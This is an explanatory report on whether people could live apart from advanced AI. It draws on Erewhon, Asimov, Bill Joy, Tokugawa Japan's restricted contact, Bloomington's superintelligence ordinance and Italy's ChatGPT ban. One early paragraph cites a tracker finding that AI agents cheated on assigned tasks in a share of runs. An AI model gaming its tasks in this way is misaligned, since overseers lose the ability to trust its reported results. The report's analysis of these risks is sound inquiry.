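# Technological isolationism and advanced AI: could humans and machines develop apart?

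## What isolation from advanced AI means

Technological isolationism is the proposal that people live apart from advanced artificial intelligence while it exists or continues to develop elsewhere. Advanced AI means systems that match or exceed skilled people across most intellectual work. This includes what the companies building it call artificial general intelligence (AGI), as well as superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Isolation appeals mostly because its supporters need not persuade the rest of the world to give anything up, but this also creates problems for them because the rest of the world can continue developing AI.

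The proposal comes in two forms. One is an enclave, a community or country that refuses advanced AI while everyone else uses it. For example, a mountain district of 200,000 people might ban AI from its schools, clinics, offices and telephones. Its doctors would read X-rays and its children would write their own essays, while software did both in the next town. People would live on both sides of the border, and in principle a local vote could create an enclave next month.

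A partition is a larger arrangement, in which humans and AI systems each keep their own territory, resources and economy. For example, a treaty might leave the inhabited continents to people and give the machines a stretch of desert, or the asteroids, where they would run their own mines and power stations. Because the other party is no longer a human society with different habits, a partition requires machines that can hold territory and keep an agreement, and nobody has built those yet. The physicist Max Tegmark's human-only zones, reserved areas in a world that AI otherwise runs, are somewhere between the two forms. In either case, the people who live without advanced AI are the isolated side, and everyone and everything else is the outside.

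Alternatives to isolation include control, integration and a shared halt. Control means building advanced AI and keeping it under human authority, which depends on alignment, or making an AI system's aims and conduct fit what people intend or value. Integration means letting humans and AI develop together, through shared institutions, mutual dependence or the enhancement of people. A shared halt is an agreement that nobody builds AI beyond a set limit. Several groups now campaign for one, and if it held, there would be no AI beyond that limit to isolate from.

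In this report, an enclave is isolated if it refuses to use advanced AI, even if it trades with the whole world and honours all its treaties. People sometimes use "isolationism" in its older foreign-policy sense when discussing AI, to mean that a nation cuts itself off from others by training its own models, making its own chips, and taxing or banning foreign ones. That is nearly the opposite of the meaning here, because a government that wants self-sufficiency in AI wants more AI inside its borders.

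An enclave that turned down AI would now be giving up much more than it would have two years ago. As of December 2026, AI systems work as agents that carry out long tasks on their own, singly or in large teams, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared in November. More than a billion people use them. They do less well where nobody can easily check the answer, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a widening gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). Whether today's systems already count as advanced AI depends on how much weight one gives that gap.

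The fears have also changed. One concerns how fast AI is improving. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. Another fear concerns how AI behaves. The security startup Gray Swan reported in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) that AI agents cheated on the tasks people set them in 0.8% of runs for the best model and 62.8% for the worst. Moving to the mountain district in response to these findings would be understandable, but it may not help.

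### Where the idea comes from

The idea is older than the computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, published a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. He treated machines as a kind of life that evolves, and raised the possibility that they would one day replace humans as the dominant species. Nine years later he developed the idea in *Erewhon*, a satirical novel about a hidden country that had once destroyed its machines.

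Centuries before the novel's narrator arrives, Erewhon's engineering was ahead of Victorian England's and improving fast. Then a professor wrote a book to prove that machines would supplant the human race. He did not think the machines of his own day were conscious in any serious way, but he argued that this was no guarantee they never would be. Machines had advanced further in a few centuries than animals had in ages, so he thought it safer to stop them early. He admitted that people had multiplied on the strength of steam power, and that taking it away would be like doubling the population without any more food. But the only alternative he saw was that machines would replace people, too gradually for anyone to feel that the moment to resist had come. Some of his countrymen expected to live comfortably under the machines, as well-kept domestic animals do under people. He thought that prospect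 dishonourable and would not argue with them.

The Erewhonians took his advice and destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years. They settled on that figure after years of arguing over a type of mangle popular with washerwomen, which was just recent enough to be destroyed. Civil war followed and, by the narrator's account, halved the population. The anti-machinists won by using every known improvement in weaponry and inventing new ones as they fought. Afterwards they banned all further invention. By the time of the story the ban needs hardly any enforcement, and scholars collect broken machinery for a museum as an English antiquarian might collect flint arrowheads.

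The novel's ending is the part most relevant to isolation. Erewhon has dealt with the machines inside its borders but done nothing about those elsewhere, and it is safe because outsiders do not know where it is. The narrator escapes to England and ends his account with a prospectus for a company that will send a gunboat up the river and ship the inhabitants to the sugar plantations of Queensland. He expects little difficulty, since the Erewhonians have no gunpowder. The ending is a satire of colonists and missionaries and should not be read as a forecast.

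Butler also gave the professor an opponent, a writer who held that machines are limbs people keep outside their bodies. He saw a spade as an extension of the forearm and called a human being a "machinate mammal". On this view, destroying the machines is a kind of amputation. The opponent lost the debate in Erewhon, but his position is an early version of integration.

Isaac Asimov put the two ways of life on different planets. In his novella "Mother Earth" (1949) the Spacers, descendants of people who settled other worlds, close their thinly populated planets to people from crowded Earth. *The Caves of Steel*, a detective novel serialised in 1953, takes place about a thousand years later. The fifty Spacer worlds now average a hundred million people each, and all are rich and rely on robot labour. Earth's eight billion people live in vast covered cities under strict rules against robots. They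 resent losing their work to robots, but have no machine uprising to fear, because built-in laws forbid Asimov's robots to harm a human. Early in the story a robot has already replaced a young man at the New York police department.

Earth in these stories is an enclave of eight billion people, and neither Earth nor the Spacers are thriving. Most Earthmen have become terrified of open air. Some Spacers have concluded that their own society, with its very long lives and shrinking numbers, is stagnating. They want to end the separation by having Earthmen and robots settle new planets together, but they have to influence opinion on Earth secretly. Because the robots are obedient, all the power in the story belongs to the people who own them. Asimov's Earth therefore shows what it might be like to live beside a richer human society, but we can learn little from it about living beside machines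 with purposes of their own.

Bill Joy addressed the subject in nonfiction with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay for the magazine *Wired*. Joy had written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and was chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. He argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) pose a danger that nuclear weapons do not. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large plants, while these technologies require mainly knowledge, which small groups can acquire, and their products can copy themselves. Joy expected computers powerful enough for human-level robots by about 2030, and he worried that people would come to depend on such machines so much that switching them off would amount to suicide.

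Joy then considered three remedies. The first was to leave Earth as quickly as possible, the most literal form of separation. He asked who would be responsible for the people left behind, who would be nearly everyone, and whether the danger wouldn't simply follow the emigrants. The second was to build technological shields. He thought any shield able to stop self-copying machines would be about as dangerous as the machines, and might attack living things much as an overactive immune system attacks the body. That left relinquishment, his term for limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons, which the 1972 and 1993 treaties on biological and chemical weapons built on.

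Joy acknowledged that relinquishment would be hard to police. Inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden research from legitimate research, which would be harder the more alike the two were. Because companies were developing the new technologies for ordinary markets, he expected inspection on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to take an oath and to report violations even when doing so would harm them personally. Relinquishment therefore means that everyone stops together, and Joy's argument counts against isolation. But his case against leaving Earth takes up only a few sentences, mostly questions, and he never explained how the danger would follow the people who left.

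Max More, a futurist who wanted technology to extend human abilities without limit, answered Joy within weeks in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He called Joy's thoughts on relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring earlier work on the subject. More also denied that people lose any of their humanity when they choose to increase their capacities. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, asked whether someone was going to tell millions of cancer patients that the search for bioengineered treatments was cancelled. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid thought that Joy had tunnel vision and had left out how societies shape their technologies. Ten years later, the legal scholar John McGinnis argued that a ban on AGI would fail because the research has both civil and military uses and is easy to hide. He thought it would be better to make safe AI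 advance faster than other kinds.

These critics were arguing against a worldwide ban, and their objections do not apply equally to isolation. McGinnis's point about hidden research is weaker here, because an enclave has to police only its own members, though hidden research next door would still pose a different form of the problem. Kurzweil's point about cures applies in full. If outsiders find a cure, a patient in the enclave will know that it exists, and somebody will have to decide whether she may leave to get it and whether she may come back.

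Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who spent the 1990s trying to evolve artificial neural networks in hardware, expected humanity to split over whether to build machines vastly more intelligent than people. He called those in favour Cosmists and those against Terrans, and he predicted a war between them with deaths in the billions. In his account, the Terrans fight rather than isolate themselves because they believe a godlike machine anywhere would threaten people everywhere. Letting the Cosmists build one would then be no safer than helping them, so the Terrans would have to act before the machine worked. This reasoning holds only if the Terrans are nearly sure that the machine would be deadly and that no border could keep it out. Someone less sure of either point might prefer living apart to starting a war, and isolation depends on there being many such people.

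### What a lasting separation needs

This separation could fail in several different ways, and preventing one does not help prevent the others. Erewhon, for example, had an excellent border but no military defences. Six questions cover the possible failures.

1. Is there a border that holds? The visitor to Erewhon brought in one forbidden machine, a pocket watch. An AI model is a file. Can the isolated side keep out what it has refused, and can it stop its own people from going to fetch it?

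2. Does the isolated side have a livelihood? Butler's professor saw that a population grows to fit its machines. Can people who refuse advanced AI still feed, heal and equip themselves, and can they do it well enough that their children stay?

3. Can the isolated side see what is happening outside? It needs some warning of new dangers, and the people who understand the machines best are the ones who work with them. How much can anyone know about a technology that they have given up?

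4. Is it safe from a stronger neighbour? The outside goes on getting more capable while the isolated side, by choice, does not. What stops the outside from sending the gunboat?

5. Are its resources secure? A neighbour need not be hostile to be ruinous. Joy quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected competing robot industries to bid the price of matter, energy and space beyond human reach. What would keep land, water and power in human hands?

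6. Who is the guardian? Somebody has to notice when one side breaks the arrangement, and has to be strong enough to do something about it. If only an advanced AI is strong enough, in what sense do the people under its protection live apart from it?

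## A historical case: Japan's two centuries of restricted contact

From the 1630s to the 1850s, the Tokugawa shogunate kept Japan's people at home and almost all Europeans out. The shogunate, a military regime based in Edo (now Tokyo), ruled from 1603 to 1868 over some 270 domains, each with its own lord, or daimyo, and its own soldiers. About 30 million people lived in Japan by the time American warships arrived to end the restrictions. Japan had an economy, an army and a foreign policy, so one can ask all six questions about it: border, livelihood, knowledge, safety, resources and guardian.

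The first rules were about people. A memorandum of 1635, translated in Vaporis's *Voices of Early Modern Japan* (2012), forbade Japanese ships to leave for foreign countries and Japanese people to go abroad. The edict of June 1636, in the University of Pittsburgh's *Sakoku Edict*, set the death penalty for leaving secretly and for coming home after living overseas. An informer who revealed the whereabouts of a Catholic priest could earn 200 or 300 pieces of silver. In 1639 the shogunate shut out the Portuguese. The next year it executed the leading members of a Portuguese mission that came from Macao to ask for trade again. The English had already given up on Japan as unprofitable, which left the Dutch. In 1641 the shogunate moved them to Dejima, a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour.

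The shoguns feared that Catholicism would bring a foreign army, and that a daimyo who traded abroad would gain money, weapons and allies, which the shoguns wanted for themselves. Machines were not among these concerns.

### A border with four gates

Four routes for foreign contact stayed open. Dutch and Chinese merchants traded at Nagasaki, which the shogunate governed directly. The lord of Tsushima, an island between Japan and Korea, handled relations with Korea. The lord of Satsuma, in the far south, dealt with the kingdom of Ryukyu (now Okinawa), and the lord of Matsumae, in the far north, dealt with the Ainu people of Ezo, a region that included most of present-day Hokkaido. Arano, in *Foreign Relations in Early Modern Japan*, counts 12 Korean missions to the shogunate between 1607 and 1811, and 18 from Ryukyu between 1634 and 1850. Japan's controls on ships, travel and trade were comparable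 to those of China and Korea.

For these reasons most historians now reject the picture of a closed country. The American historian Ronald Toby did the most to overturn it, according to *Japan and the World, 1450-1770* (2007). *Japanese Perspectives on the Time/Space of 'Early Modernity'* (Wigen, 2000) quotes his argument that Japan remained part of East Asia in its diplomacy, scholarship, intelligence-gathering and trade even after its isolation was supposedly complete. The word *sakoku*, or "closed country", came into use only around 1801. Foreign ships were by then pressing for entry, and officials began to describe their controls as a sacred law handed down by the founders.

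Toby's correction is right, but Japan's foreign trade was small. By the 1820s only three or four Chinese junks came each year, and the Dutch could send one ship. In *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, Bernhofen and Brown (2005) estimate that exports on Dutch and Chinese ships were about 1.2 cents per person in the mid-1840s, compared with 17 cents in 1860, the first full year of open trade. Trade with Korea had nearly ceased by 1770. Japan had contact with neighbours that were not industrialising either, but almost none with the countries that were.

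Illegal trade also continued despite the restrictions. The lord of Tsushima ran a large unauthorised trade with Korea and took care to hide it from Edo, and smuggling was rampant at Nagasaki in the decades after 1685. The shogunate could tolerate this because a little extra silk did not threaten it. It cared about priests, guns and alliances, which were easier to spot.

### What Japan went without

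Tokugawa Japan could support itself. It had competitive markets, good coastal shipping and specialised regions, and its farmers learned to produce silk, sugar and cotton that the country had once imported. But in a 2005 book excerpted in Far Outliers' *Prudence of Tokugawa Isolation* (2024), Peter Woolley describes a recurring threat of famine, which he attributes to overpopulation and restricted trade. He nonetheless thinks seclusion looked prudent in the seventeenth century, when the Manchus were conquering China and the Thirty Years' War was ruining Germany.

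How much richer would the Japanese have been with open trade? Bernhofen and Brown could attempt an answer because Japan went from almost no trade to almost free trade within about seven years, under foreign pressure and before it had imported much new technology. They asked how much extra income the Japanese would have needed in 1851–53, at the prices of those years, to afford what they could have consumed if they had been trading. In symbols,

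$$\Delta W = p^a c^f - p^a c^a \le p^a T$$

where $p^a$ is the list of prices before trade, $c^f$ and $c^a$ are what the country consumes with and without trade, and $T$ is its imports minus its exports. Suppose that Japan swaps silk for cloth and that each is worth two coins on the world market. At the old Japanese prices the silk was worth one coin and the cloth three. The trade balances abroad, yet by the old prices Japan has gained two coins. The true gain may be smaller, because producing more silk takes workers and land away from other things and becomes more expensive as it expands. The formula ignores that cost and therefore gives an upper limit.

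Bernhofen and Brown applied pre-opening prices, which they had for most traded goods, to the trade of 1868–75, scaled down slightly for economic growth. The gain from trade was about 0.22 ryo (a gold coin) per person per year. Nobody had recorded national income in the early 1850s, so they estimated it twice, working forward from one well-documented domain in 1840 and backward from national figures for about 1880. Under the growth rates they trusted most, the gain was between 5.8% and 8.9% of GDP, which they summarise as at most 8 or 9%. Bernhofen and Brown (2012) later found that suspending trade after the opening would have reduced the economy's productive capacity by between 6.3% and 7.7%.

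I would not lean too hard on the decimals.

Nearly two thirds of the estimated gain comes from woollen cloth and muskets, and the old prices for those goods are based on a few cargoes and reports of what the Dutch charged for weapons. Still, the estimate is far below the 65% that the economist J. Richard Huber proposed in 1971. Huber relied on the wages of urban workers, and his comparison extended into the late 1870s, when Western technology was beginning to arrive.

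That technology is the main thing the lower figure leaves out. Between the 1780s and 1840, new methods cut the real price of cotton cloth and yarn in the West by three quarters and that of iron by three fifths. Japanese workers were still spinning by hand, and their ironmaking resembled that of fifteenth-century Europe. Bernhofen and Brown think the gains from trade that build up over time are probably much larger than those they measured. A society might put up with being 8% poorer for a very long time. But the loss from missing the Industrial Revolution grew from small in 1790 to enormous by 1850, and no one in Japan had to face it until foreigners arrived with what the new industries had produced.

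Opening the ports did not fix this by itself. In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) found that in the late nineteenth century countries moved into the new industries only if their people had access to written technical knowledge in their own language. They also found that Japan made this shift only after its government had put vast amounts of such knowledge into Japanese.

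### Watching the world through the Dutch

From 1641, the shogunate let the Dutch trade only if they reported what they knew of the outside world, especially any Portuguese or Spanish plans against Japan. From 1666, the reports had to be in writing. When a ship came in, Japanese interpreters questioned the head of the Dutch trading post and wrote up his answers. He signed the report, and the Nagasaki magistrate sent it to Edo.

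At first the shogunate could check these reports against others. In 1683 crews from Siam (now Thailand) told Nagasaki officials that Chinese troops had taken over Cambodia. The magistrate asked the Dutch about it, and was upset that they had not mentioned it earlier. But fewer junks came from Southeast Asia after 1715, and by mid-century the Dutch had a near-monopoly on news from west of China. Matsukata, in *From the Threat of Roman Catholicism to the Shadow of Western Imperialism*, quotes a 1758 letter in which the head of the trading post boasted that the Japanese would believe almost anything. He had used the fighting in Bengal to explain a shortage of silk, which the Dutch did not want to import anyway, and to seek permission for an extra ship. Officials in Nagasaki concluded that Bengal was in trouble because it had let in too many European nations. There was some truth in this, but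 it also suited the Dutch, who did not correct them.

The Dutch lied more as their position weakened. After Napoleon put his brother Louis on the Dutch throne in 1806, they told the shogunate that the Dutch royal family had adopted him. The lies became harder to keep up once Russian and British ships began bringing other versions of events to Nagasaki.

Japanese scholars also learned about Europe for themselves by studying European books that came through Nagasaki. This "Dutch learning" began mainly with medicine and widened around 1800 to include military science, but little of it reached Japanese workshops. Political ideas were difficult too. The University of Tokyo's *Tell us of the Opium War* (2013) notes that the interpreters had never encountered words such as "treaty" and "colony".

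The system worked best when Japan was in the most danger. Since 1825, Japanese officials had been under orders to drive off foreign ships by force. In 1840, after Britain and China went to war over the opium trade, the Dutch began sending special reports on the war. On 20 July 1842, the head of the Dutch trading post passed on news that Britain planned to send ships to open Japan's ports once the war was over. On 28 August, the shogunate withdrew the 1825 order and told officials to give passing ships firewood and water instead. Matsukata (2011) writes in *King Willem II's 1844 Letter to the Shogun* that the news seems to have been the immediate cause, though how the shogunate reached its decision remains unclear.

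Two years later the Dutch king wrote to the shogun, warning that Japan might suffer China's fate and advising him to soften the laws against foreigners. The king presented his advice as disinterested, but Matsukata shows from Dutch archives that his ministers mainly wanted to learn whether Japan meant to open, and hoped to keep their monopoly if it did not. The shogunate replied that the Dutch should send no more letters. In 1851 the Dutch colonial government decided to keep an American plan for Japan secret to avoid alarming the Japanese. A year later, however, it sent them a draft treaty, and its special reports included rumours that the American commodore Matthew Perry was coming. The shogunate therefore had some warning, which could help it avoid provoking a war but came too late for it to build a navy.

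### Did Japan give up the gun?

Noel Perrin's well-known book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) is about the weakness of Japan's defences. Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. Perrin, an American essayist, argued that the Japanese then turned from guns back to the sword. The shogunate brought gunmaking under central licence, and production dwindled. He meant this as a lesson for the nuclear age, since it suggested that an advanced society could abandon an advanced weapon. If he was right, it would be a good precedent for the relinquishment that Bill Joy wanted.

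His critics reply that Japan kept its guns. In "The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan" (2009), the historian David Howell described a countryside where guns were common and farmers used them against the boar and deer that ate their crops. The domains also kept guns in their armouries, and schools continued to teach gunnery. Guns lost most of their military importance because the wars had stopped, which could happen without a change in attitudes towards them.

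Morillo (1995), in *Guns and Government*, gives the critics some indirect support. Morillo compares Japan with Europe and argues that stronger governments, which could assemble and drill large bodies of infantry, did more than guns to transform warfare in the sixteenth century. If so, a government that had beaten or absorbed all its rivals had little reason to keep improving its weapons.

Although Japan kept its guns, Perrin was right that it stopped improving them. Its weapons technology stagnated for two hundred years, and muskets were among the goods it bought most eagerly after the opening. Falling behind was safe as long as no country with better weapons sent a fleet, so the case provides little evidence about whether a society can renounce a weapon while its rivals are developing it.

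### How the isolation ended

Perry arrived in July 1853 with a squadron of warships and threatened to bombard Edo unless Japan agreed to a treaty. Some officials wanted to give way until Japan had rearmed. Others feared that giving way would show the daimyo how weak the shogunate was. The shogunate signed a first treaty in March 1854 and agreed in 1858 to open its ports to trade, which began on 4 July 1859. The treaties capped Japan's tariffs at 5%. When some Japanese leaders still resisted, Western ships shelled Shimonoseki in 1864.

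The shogunate enforced its restrictions effectively at home, with magistrates, informers and the death penalty, but no outside power protected them. Abroad it had only the Dutch, who liked to present themselves as Japan's shield. In 1843 the shogunate banned foreigners from surveying the Japanese coast and expected the Dutch to make the English obey. The head of the Dutch trading post thought this impossible, and even the Japanese interpreters agreed that the instruction was absurd. The Netherlands was much weaker than Britain and badly short of money, and its main interest was keeping its own place at Nagasaki.

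Japan did keep its land. A Nagasaki magistrate wrote in the mid-1840s that Britain and France wanted trade and had no wish to invade, and the treaties confirmed this. Japan was partly lucky. The kingdom of Ryukyu was smaller and had a stronger neighbour close by. Satsuma invaded it in 1609, and Japan formally absorbed it in 1879, as *A New Interpretation of the Bakufu's Refusal to Open the Ryukyus* recounts.

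Outlying domains played a leading part in overthrowing the shogunate in 1868, only nine years after it opened the border. The new Meiji government, named after the emperor's reign, abolished all the domains in 1871. *Japan's Industrial Revolution* describes how quickly the country then built up its transport, communications and light industry. In 1876 Japan used warships to force an unequal treaty of its own on Korea.

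The rules changed little between 1640 and 1850, so they failed mostly because of changes outside Japan. In the seventeenth century, a European expedition would have had to sail halfway around the world to attack a country full of experienced soldiers. As Wigen notes, the balance of power in East Asia favoured the local governments until the middle of the nineteenth century. Then industry gave Western countries better weapons, and steamships shortened the voyage. Britain forced China open just over a decade before Japan was opened, despite China's larger resources and somewhat different system of controls. Japan's isolation lasted while distance protected it and no country within reach was far stronger. It is hard to find a policy, other than earlier industrialisation, that would have preserved it in 1853.

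### Where the comparison with AI fails

In some ways Japan had an easier task than an enclave would have today. Foreign things arrived by ship, mostly at a few places where officials could meet them, whereas AI software can arrive over any network connection. The shogunate could execute people for leaving, but a community founded on free choice could not. Japan also had more time, since roughly eighty years passed between the first water-powered cotton mills and Perry's arrival, while AI systems now change substantially within a single year.

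Other differences make it hard to predict from Japan's case whether an enclave without AI would do better or worse. The shogunate never objected to foreign technology as such, and encouraged its scholars to look for useful knowledge in Dutch books. An enclave that refused AI on principle would have less reason to learn about it, though its members might be more willing to accept the losses because they would know what they were giving up. The estimate of 8 or 9% measures what Japan lost by not trading silk and tea for cloth and muskets in the 1850s, so we cannot use it to estimate what a country would lose by refusing machines that do intellectual work.

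The way Japan's isolation ended may be the part of this case that applies least to AI. The Americans and Europeans who forced their way in wanted to trade, and they needed Japanese merchants, silk growers and officials to do it, so Japan still had something to bargain with after it had lost the military contest. It could then catch up within a few decades because its people could learn to do everything that the foreigners did. An enclave facing a richer human society might hope for the same, but people living apart from advanced AI would be dealing with machines that might not need anything they could make, and whose abilities they might never be able to learn.

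## Where the border would run and what would cross it

An enclave's officials would find advanced AI harder to recognise than the shogunate's officials found priests or cannons, because it has no particular shape and may be running on a computer a thousand miles away. Someone would first have to write a definition of what counts as advanced AI. An American city council tried to do this in the autumn of 2026.

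### Bloomington's ordinance

On 4 November the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 7–0, with two members absent, to prohibit anyone from distributing or deploying superintelligence within the city limits. Bloomington may be the first city to pass such a ban. An enclave would ban much more, since Bloomington's residents could still use every AI system that now exists. But the council, like an enclave, had to define what it was banning.

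Council member Dave Rollo wrote the ordinance. It covers technology capable of "vastly outperforming any human" in measures of intelligence and of improving itself autonomously, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere*. Violators could face fines of $2,500 a day. The city could also refer a case to the county prosecutor, as WBIW reported in *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026).

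The council softened the draft before the vote. It removed possible fines for people who merely use a banned system and dropped a rule requiring 95% of eligible voters to agree before the city could repeal the ban. RedState's hostile opinion piece *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It* (2026) mentions another condition for repeal, that scientists agree with 99.9999% certainty that the technology is safe. (The piece treats the 95% rule as still in force, but Indiana Public Media reports otherwise.) Both conditions look like attempts to quantify a 2025 appeal that the City of Bloomington had cited in an earlier resolution on AI risk. In that appeal, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be safe and strong public support for it.

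Rollo admits that the city can't currently enforce the ban, because experts disagree about where the threshold lies and when anyone will reach it. He suggests setting it at the point where AI does essentially all the training of new AI. That is more definite than "vastly outperforming", but only someone inside the company could check it. Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University who works on cybersecurity, called the ordinance well intentioned but pointless, and compared it to a law banning drugs that are "too strong" without saying how strong that is. Even with a perfect definition, the city would have trouble applying the ban. It would cover a company whose only presence in Bloomington was an app on somebody's laptop, and RedState points out that a police officer who saw the app open couldn't test the software behind it.

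Rollo replies that fining OpenAI $2,500 a day was never the point. He imagines hundreds of cities passing the same law, until state and federal legislators have to take the matter up. He also thinks that local laws could give individuals grounds to sue AI companies. This is a reasonable political strategy, and it doesn't depend on any one city being able to test software. But its goal is a shared halt. If it works, it will be because higher governments have acted, and we would learn little about whether Bloomington could have kept superintelligence out by itself.

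The city has no ban for now. Mayor Kerry Thomson refused to sign the ordinance on 19 November, which amounts to a veto under Indiana law. Six of the nine council members can override her, but Rollo said he still hoped to work with her on a version she would sign (Askins, 2026, *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*).

### AI inside ordinary things

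Some cities are defining data centres by things an inspector can measure. Springfield, Missouri, is considering a bill that would class them by electrical power as "large" above 25 megawatts, "medium" from 5 to 25, and "micro" below 5. Even with these thresholds, members of a local technology council worried that the city would regulate them as data centres because they work with computers, and planners added a separate class for telecommunications facilities, according to KSMU's *Springfield City Council postpones vote on bill providing definitions for data centers* (2026). In Jacksonville, Illinois, an alderman objected that a citizens' draft of a moratorium would have ruled out ordinary server rooms, such as the one at the radio station where he was being interviewed (WLDS, *Jacksonville Alderman discusses Data Center Moratorium Ordinance proposal*).

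A careful lawyer can probably fix these drafting problems. The larger difficulty is that a rule about buildings controls only where the machines are, so everyone in Springfield could still use a model running in Virginia. Limits on computing power, such as those proposed by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, are measurable in the same way, but they restrict AI developers, and an enclave has to restrict users.

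AI use is much harder to see. Cate observes that AI is already used in cars, communication and automation, often where people barely notice it. In Portland, Oregon, the council president proposed a moratorium on AI until December 2027. But the city had already approved Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, for its employees, and Copilot is built into Word and Excel, according to Owendoff (2026), in *Opposition to Proposed Chapter 34.20*, an open letter against the moratorium. A clerk may therefore be using AI in a spreadsheet without having decided to, and it takes some effort to find out whether she is.

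Suppose the mountain district of 200,000 people wants a rule for its shops. It could ban any product with an AI model inside it, and an engineer could enforce this by taking products apart, though the district would lose many new cars and telephones. It could ban products that call on AI somewhere else, such as a translation app, and enforce this by cutting the connection. Or it could ban anything that people outside had used AI to make. An engineer couldn't enforce this last ban by inspecting products, because a bolt designed by an AI system can be identical to one designed by a person. The district would need paperwork from every supplier, and from each supplier's suppliers, much as shops now rely on certificates for organic food.

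The Erewhonians settled a similar problem with a cutoff date. An enclave could accept only goods and software that existed before, say, November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The rule would be clear, but it would exclude every later medicine and every later fix to old software, including security patches.

### Online services and Italy's ban

Online services should be the easiest channel to close, since a government can order the company running them to stop. On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data in bulk to train its models. The block ended in late April after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

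Two economists at Monash University used the ban as a natural experiment. Their data came from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, which records the time of every change. They measured how much Italian programmers' output changed from the week before the ban to the days after it, then subtracted the change among programmers in neighbouring countries over the same period. If nothing else affected only the Italians during that time, the difference is the effect of the ban.

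Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France around the time of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a finished piece of software on a given day fell by half in the first two working days of the ban, down 1.2 percentage points from an average of about 2.4%. Output then recovered, and broader measures of activity showed no clear change even in those two days.

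A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which followed over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and reached different results. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before, with a small decline in routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce anything on each of the first two working days without ChatGPT, and the quality of their work rose. A plausible explanation is that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's errors because they could not recognise them. However, *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, estimates that Italian users' productivity fell by 8.7% in the first week.

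Studies of the same few weeks in Italy found that output halved, rose modestly or fell modestly, depending on the sample and the definition of output. These results are weak evidence of what an enclave would lose. The ban covered only ChatGPT, while GitHub's own AI coding assistant and the rival chatbots Claude and Bard kept working. The ChatGPT of 2023 was also much weaker than the agents programmers use now.

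The ban is more useful as evidence about borders. Anyone in Italy could get round it with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer in Rome appear to be in another country, or with Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Guides soon appeared online. To see whether people followed them, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a weighted mix of other EU countries whose figures had tracked Italy's before the ban. Tor use and Google searches about VPNs both rose significantly in Italy. In the later version of their paper they call this evidence tentative, and a search is only a sign of interest, but people did begin looking for a way round the ban within days.

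Evasion also makes the cost of a ban look smaller than it is. If a share $c$ of users get round the ban and lose nothing, then

$$\text{measured effect} = (1 - c) \times \text{true effect}$$

If 30% evaded, a measured fall of 8.7% would mean a fall of about 12.4% among those who obeyed. *Beyond Code* therefore gives a separate estimate for the first week, before many people had regained access.

Larger and stricter countries have limited AI use more than Italy did, but they have not ended it. China and Russia are both on Kreitmeir and Raschky's list of places where ChatGPT is unavailable. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Daniotti, Wachs, Feng and colleagues estimated that at the end of 2024 AI wrote about 30% of the Python code on GitHub from programmers in the United States, 15% in Russia and 12% in China. Some of the Chinese share must come from China's own models, and Russia differs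 from the United States in many ways besides its access to ChatGPT. Still, a government that wanted its programmers to work without AI would be far from that goal at 15%.

In January 2025 Italy's authority also ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek's chatbot app disappeared from Italian app stores. But the company had already published the model itself, so Italians could download it from other sites and run it on their own machines.

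### Models as files

DeepSeek's model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published its parameters, the numbers set during training. Once a model's parameters are public, there is no provider to fine and no central service to switch off. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the best closed ones, so new capabilities soon become free to download.

These files would be hard for customs officers to find because they fit on very small devices. Engineers commonly compress a model to about four bits per parameter. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes, and two fit on a one-terabyte memory card the size of a fingernail. Running one is harder, because it requires a computer with enough fast memory to hold the whole model, and such a computer costs thousands of dollars. A model with eight billion parameters needs only four gigabytes and runs on a good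 phone, but it can do much less.

Travellers could therefore bring in AI without any connection to the outside. If 5% of the mountain district's residents worked or studied across the border, 10,000 people would cross it twice a day, making 4.4 million crossings over a year of 220 working days. Searching travellers at one crossing in a thousand would mean looking through people's private files 4,400 times a year, and nearly all crossings would still go unchecked. A commuter could also ask an AI system about her daughter's rash during her lunch hour across the border and bring home only the answer.

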